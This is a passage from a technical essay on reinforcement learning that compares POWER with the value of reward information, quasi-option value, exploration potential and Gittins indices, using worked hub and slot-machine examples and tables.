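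The economic argument also reverses when only the irreversible act yields information. Attanasi and Montesano describe 1984 results by Freeman and by Miller and Lad in which the best policy is to develop at least a small part of the land to learn. In Freeman's model, any amount of development reveals everything.

This supports exploration, but only if the agent can commit a small part of what it has. Someone prospecting for oil can drill one hole and leave the rest of the land alone, but a robot that goes through a one-way door commits itself completely. Attanasi and Montesano assume, more realistically, that more development makes discovery more likely. They find that the chance to learn by testing can lead to more preservation now, because partial development often replaces full development.

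### Four values in a fixed order

When the agent knows where its actions lead but not what they pay, we can place POWER and optimism on one scale with the value of learning. For every state,

value of planning for the average reward ≤ value of the best learning policy ≤ average optimal value ≤ optimistic value

An agent that plans for the average reward replaces each unknown reward with its mean and never revises the plan. An agent following the best learning policy starts from the same beliefs but adapts as it observes rewards, and its choices account for what each action might reveal. The average optimal value assumes that the agent knows the reward function from the start. The optimistic value assumes that every unknown reward is the maximum.

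A learning agent could ignore what it observes and follow the fixed plan, so its best policy is worth at least as much as that plan. An agent that knows the reward function could follow the learning agent's policy, so knowing is worth at least as much as learning under every reward function, and therefore on average. The last inequality holds because raising rewards cannot lower an optimal value, as Turner proves in a lemma.

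Dimitrakakis proves a version of the first two inequalities that also covers unknown transitions in *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009). The lowest value in this version is the average value, across the possible models, of the policy that is best for the average model. When only rewards are unknown, this equals the optimal value for the average reward, because a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) compares this lower bound with the value of a "blind" policy, which always takes the same action.

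The best learning policy is by far the hardest of the four to compute. The planner has to consider every sequence of actions and observations, and the tree of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. The average optimal value, like POWER, can be estimated by sampling, which is much easier. Dimitrakakis uses such estimates to decide which branches of the tree to expand.

### The chain for hubs

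Suppose a hub has two outcomes, each with a fixed, unknown reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the first choice is final, the per-step values in the chain are 1/2, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. The best learning policy does no better than planning for the average, because the agent learns the reward only after its choice is final.

Now suppose the agent can move freely from either outcome to the other. It tries one and finds a reward of x. With γ = 0.9, trying the other and then keeping the better one is worth

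0.1 · 1/2 + 0.9 · (1 + x²)/2 = 0.5 + 0.45x²

This exceeds x when x is below 0.76, so the agent tries the second outcome 76% of the time. From the second step on, it gets an average of 0.657. Adding the first step gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.657 ≈ 0.64.

For k outcomes, let t = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ be the reward at which the agent stops searching. The best learning policy is then worth

t − γᵏtᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)

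The table gives the results. Average optimal value appears after the subtraction and rescaling that turn it into POWER.

| Outcomes | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for the average reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best learning policy, first choice final | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best learning policy, free switching, γ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Best learning policy, free switching, γ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
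| POWER | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Optimistic value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every hub has the same lowest value and the same highest value, so neither can be used to rank the hubs. With free switching, the best learning policy ranks the hubs as POWER does, but its gains from additional outcomes stop much sooner. At γ = 0.9, an agent with a hundred outcomes settles for the first one above 0.76, because further search would lose more reward than it is likely to gain. The same hub has a POWER of 0.99 because POWER is calculated as if the agent knew its reward function before choosing.

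The formula relating POWER to the maximum accounts for the difference between the last two rows. It does not apply to a learning agent's values because it also assumes that the agent knows the rewards when it chooses.

### The value of knowing the reward

Turner's dissertation defines the value of reward information as the average optimal value minus the optimal value for the average reward. It proves that this difference is never negative, using the same argument used for the chain, but leaves open the question of when the difference is small.

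For IID rewards, we can answer this directly. The optimal value for the average reward is m/(1 − γ) in every state, where m is the average reward per step. Substituting this into the definition of POWER gives

POWER(s) = m + (1 − γ)/γ · value of reward information in s

The value of reward information is therefore small exactly where POWER is close to the average reward. It is zero in a dead end or the forced corridor, and small at the fork between two long corridors.

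The dissertation contains an error that matters here. It describes optimal value as concave in the reward function, but optimal value is convex. For a fixed policy, the value is a weighted sum of rewards, and the optimal value is the largest of these sums. If an agent is offered a mixture of two reward functions, with weights λ and 1 − λ, any policy earns the same mixture of what it would earn under each. It can't earn more than the optimum under either, so

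V*(λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂) ≤ λV*(R₁) + (1 − λ)V*(R₂)

This is the definition of convexity. For example, suppose one reward function assigns 1 to the first of two outcomes and 0 to the second, and another does the reverse. The optimal value per step is 1 under each, but only 1/2 under their average. If optimal value were concave, information about the reward would never have positive value. Turner's proof that the value of this information is never negative doesn't use the mistaken claim of concavity, so the proof still holds.

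The link with quasi-option value becomes exact if the agent learns its reward function one step after it moves. Under IID rewards, entering a state is then worth (1 − γ)m + γ · POWER per step, so the prospect of information adds γ · (POWER − m). The dissertation studies a game with similar timing, in which a person tells an AI system its objective only after the system has begun to act.

In the robot's building at γ = 0.9, option value adds 0.15 to the value of entering the landing and nothing to that of entering the closet. With the one-way hatch, it adds 0.21 to the value of entering the closet. A robot in the hall that will learn its task after the move should therefore choose the closet, as POWER predicts. A robot that already knows its task goes to the landing 65% of the time, as optimality probability predicts.

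### Uncertainty without option value

Measures of how much an agent has left to learn can give credit for information that is useless to it. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, tries to avoid this by measuring ignorance in units of reward. The measure takes the best policy for each possible environment and finds the absolute difference between that policy's true value there and the agent's estimate of it. It then averages these differences, weighting each environment by the probability the agent assigns to it. In Leike's example, an agent chooses among three slot machines with mean payoffs of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. An agent that seeks any information keeps returning to the third machine, while one that follows exploration potential concentrates on the first two.

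Even exploration potential differs from option value. For an agent that estimates each untried outcome at its mean, with uniformly distributed rewards, we derive an exploration potential of 1/4 both for a single terminal outcome and for a choice of two. The value of reward information per step is 0 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. With only one outcome, the agent may be very wrong about the reward, but correcting the error would not change what it does.

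In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) divide the value of a learning agent's position into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical state would be worth if it still had only its initial beliefs. The value of information is how much more the state is worth given what the agent has observed. In their classification, bonuses for rare states signal only the value of information, while optimism bonuses also signal that a state offers a good opportunity. Empowerment signals the value of information but steers the agent away from states it may be overvaluing.

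After the agent enters the one-way door, the value of information is positive if the reward turns out to be above average and negative if it is below. It averages zero because nothing the agent learns there can affect its decisions.

The best learning policy can stop exploring early, like the Bayesian agent described above, or never start. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar hatches on a weed it can eat, near a bush that is a better source of food 10% of the time. If its discount rate is low enough, the caterpillar should eat the weed and never check the bush.

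### The Gittins index

In one class of problems, an exploration bonus is exactly an option value. The agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs, and a machine doesn't change unless the agent plays it. The Gittins index assigns each machine a number, and always playing the machine with the highest number is optimal.

Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, defines the Gittins index as the largest tax λ per play at which a single machine is still worth playing. The agent may quit at any time after the first play.

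Suppose a machine has a uniform reward between 0 and 1 that one play reveals exactly. The agent pays the tax once to find out, then continues only if the reward exceeds the tax. The index solves

(1/2 − λ) + γ/(1 − γ) · (1 − λ)²/2 = 0

At γ = 0.9 the fair tax is 0.76, the same reward at which the learning agent in the hub stopped searching. If the agent couldn't quit, the fair tax would be the average reward, 0.5. The extra 0.26 is the value of being able to stop after a bad result. This bonus disappears when the first choice is final, but R-max still adds its own bonus in that case.

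Even an ideal bonus for each action doesn't track POWER. The index for an untried door depends only on that door, so it is the same whether the hub has one untried door or a hundred. The number of doors does affect the value of the best learning policy, which depends on all of them.

Upper-confidence methods, such as Strehl and Littman's interval method, replace the index with a high but plausible estimate of the mean payoff. Russo proves that, for normally distributed payoffs, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the agent's beliefs about the mean as γ approaches 1. The agent believes the true mean has probability γ of being below this quantile. The table compares the index with the quantile when one play reveals the payoff exactly. The normal columns give values in standard deviations above the mean.

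| γ | Index, uniform | Quantile, uniform | Index, normal | Quantile, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.44 | 3.09 |

In the uniform case, the gap shrinks from 0.14 to 0.03. In the normal case, it is wider at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.9, so Russo's limit is not very informative at the discount rates compared here. The upper-confidence estimate is too high throughout the table, so an agent that uses it explores too much.

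Noise widens the gap between the index and the quantile. When each play gives only a rough indication of the payoff, the agent needs many plays to benefit from the option to quit, so the index falls while the quantile stays the same. Russo warns that upper-confidence methods can waste effort when the noise is large relative to the time available.

A deadline has a similar effect. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) uses an index that depends on the number of rounds left. For the uniform machine with no noise, we derive an index of 0.76 with ten rounds left, 0.59 with two and 0.50 with one. On the last round, the result can't improve any later decision, but a count-based bonus such as β/√n is no smaller, because it doesn't depend on the number of rounds left.
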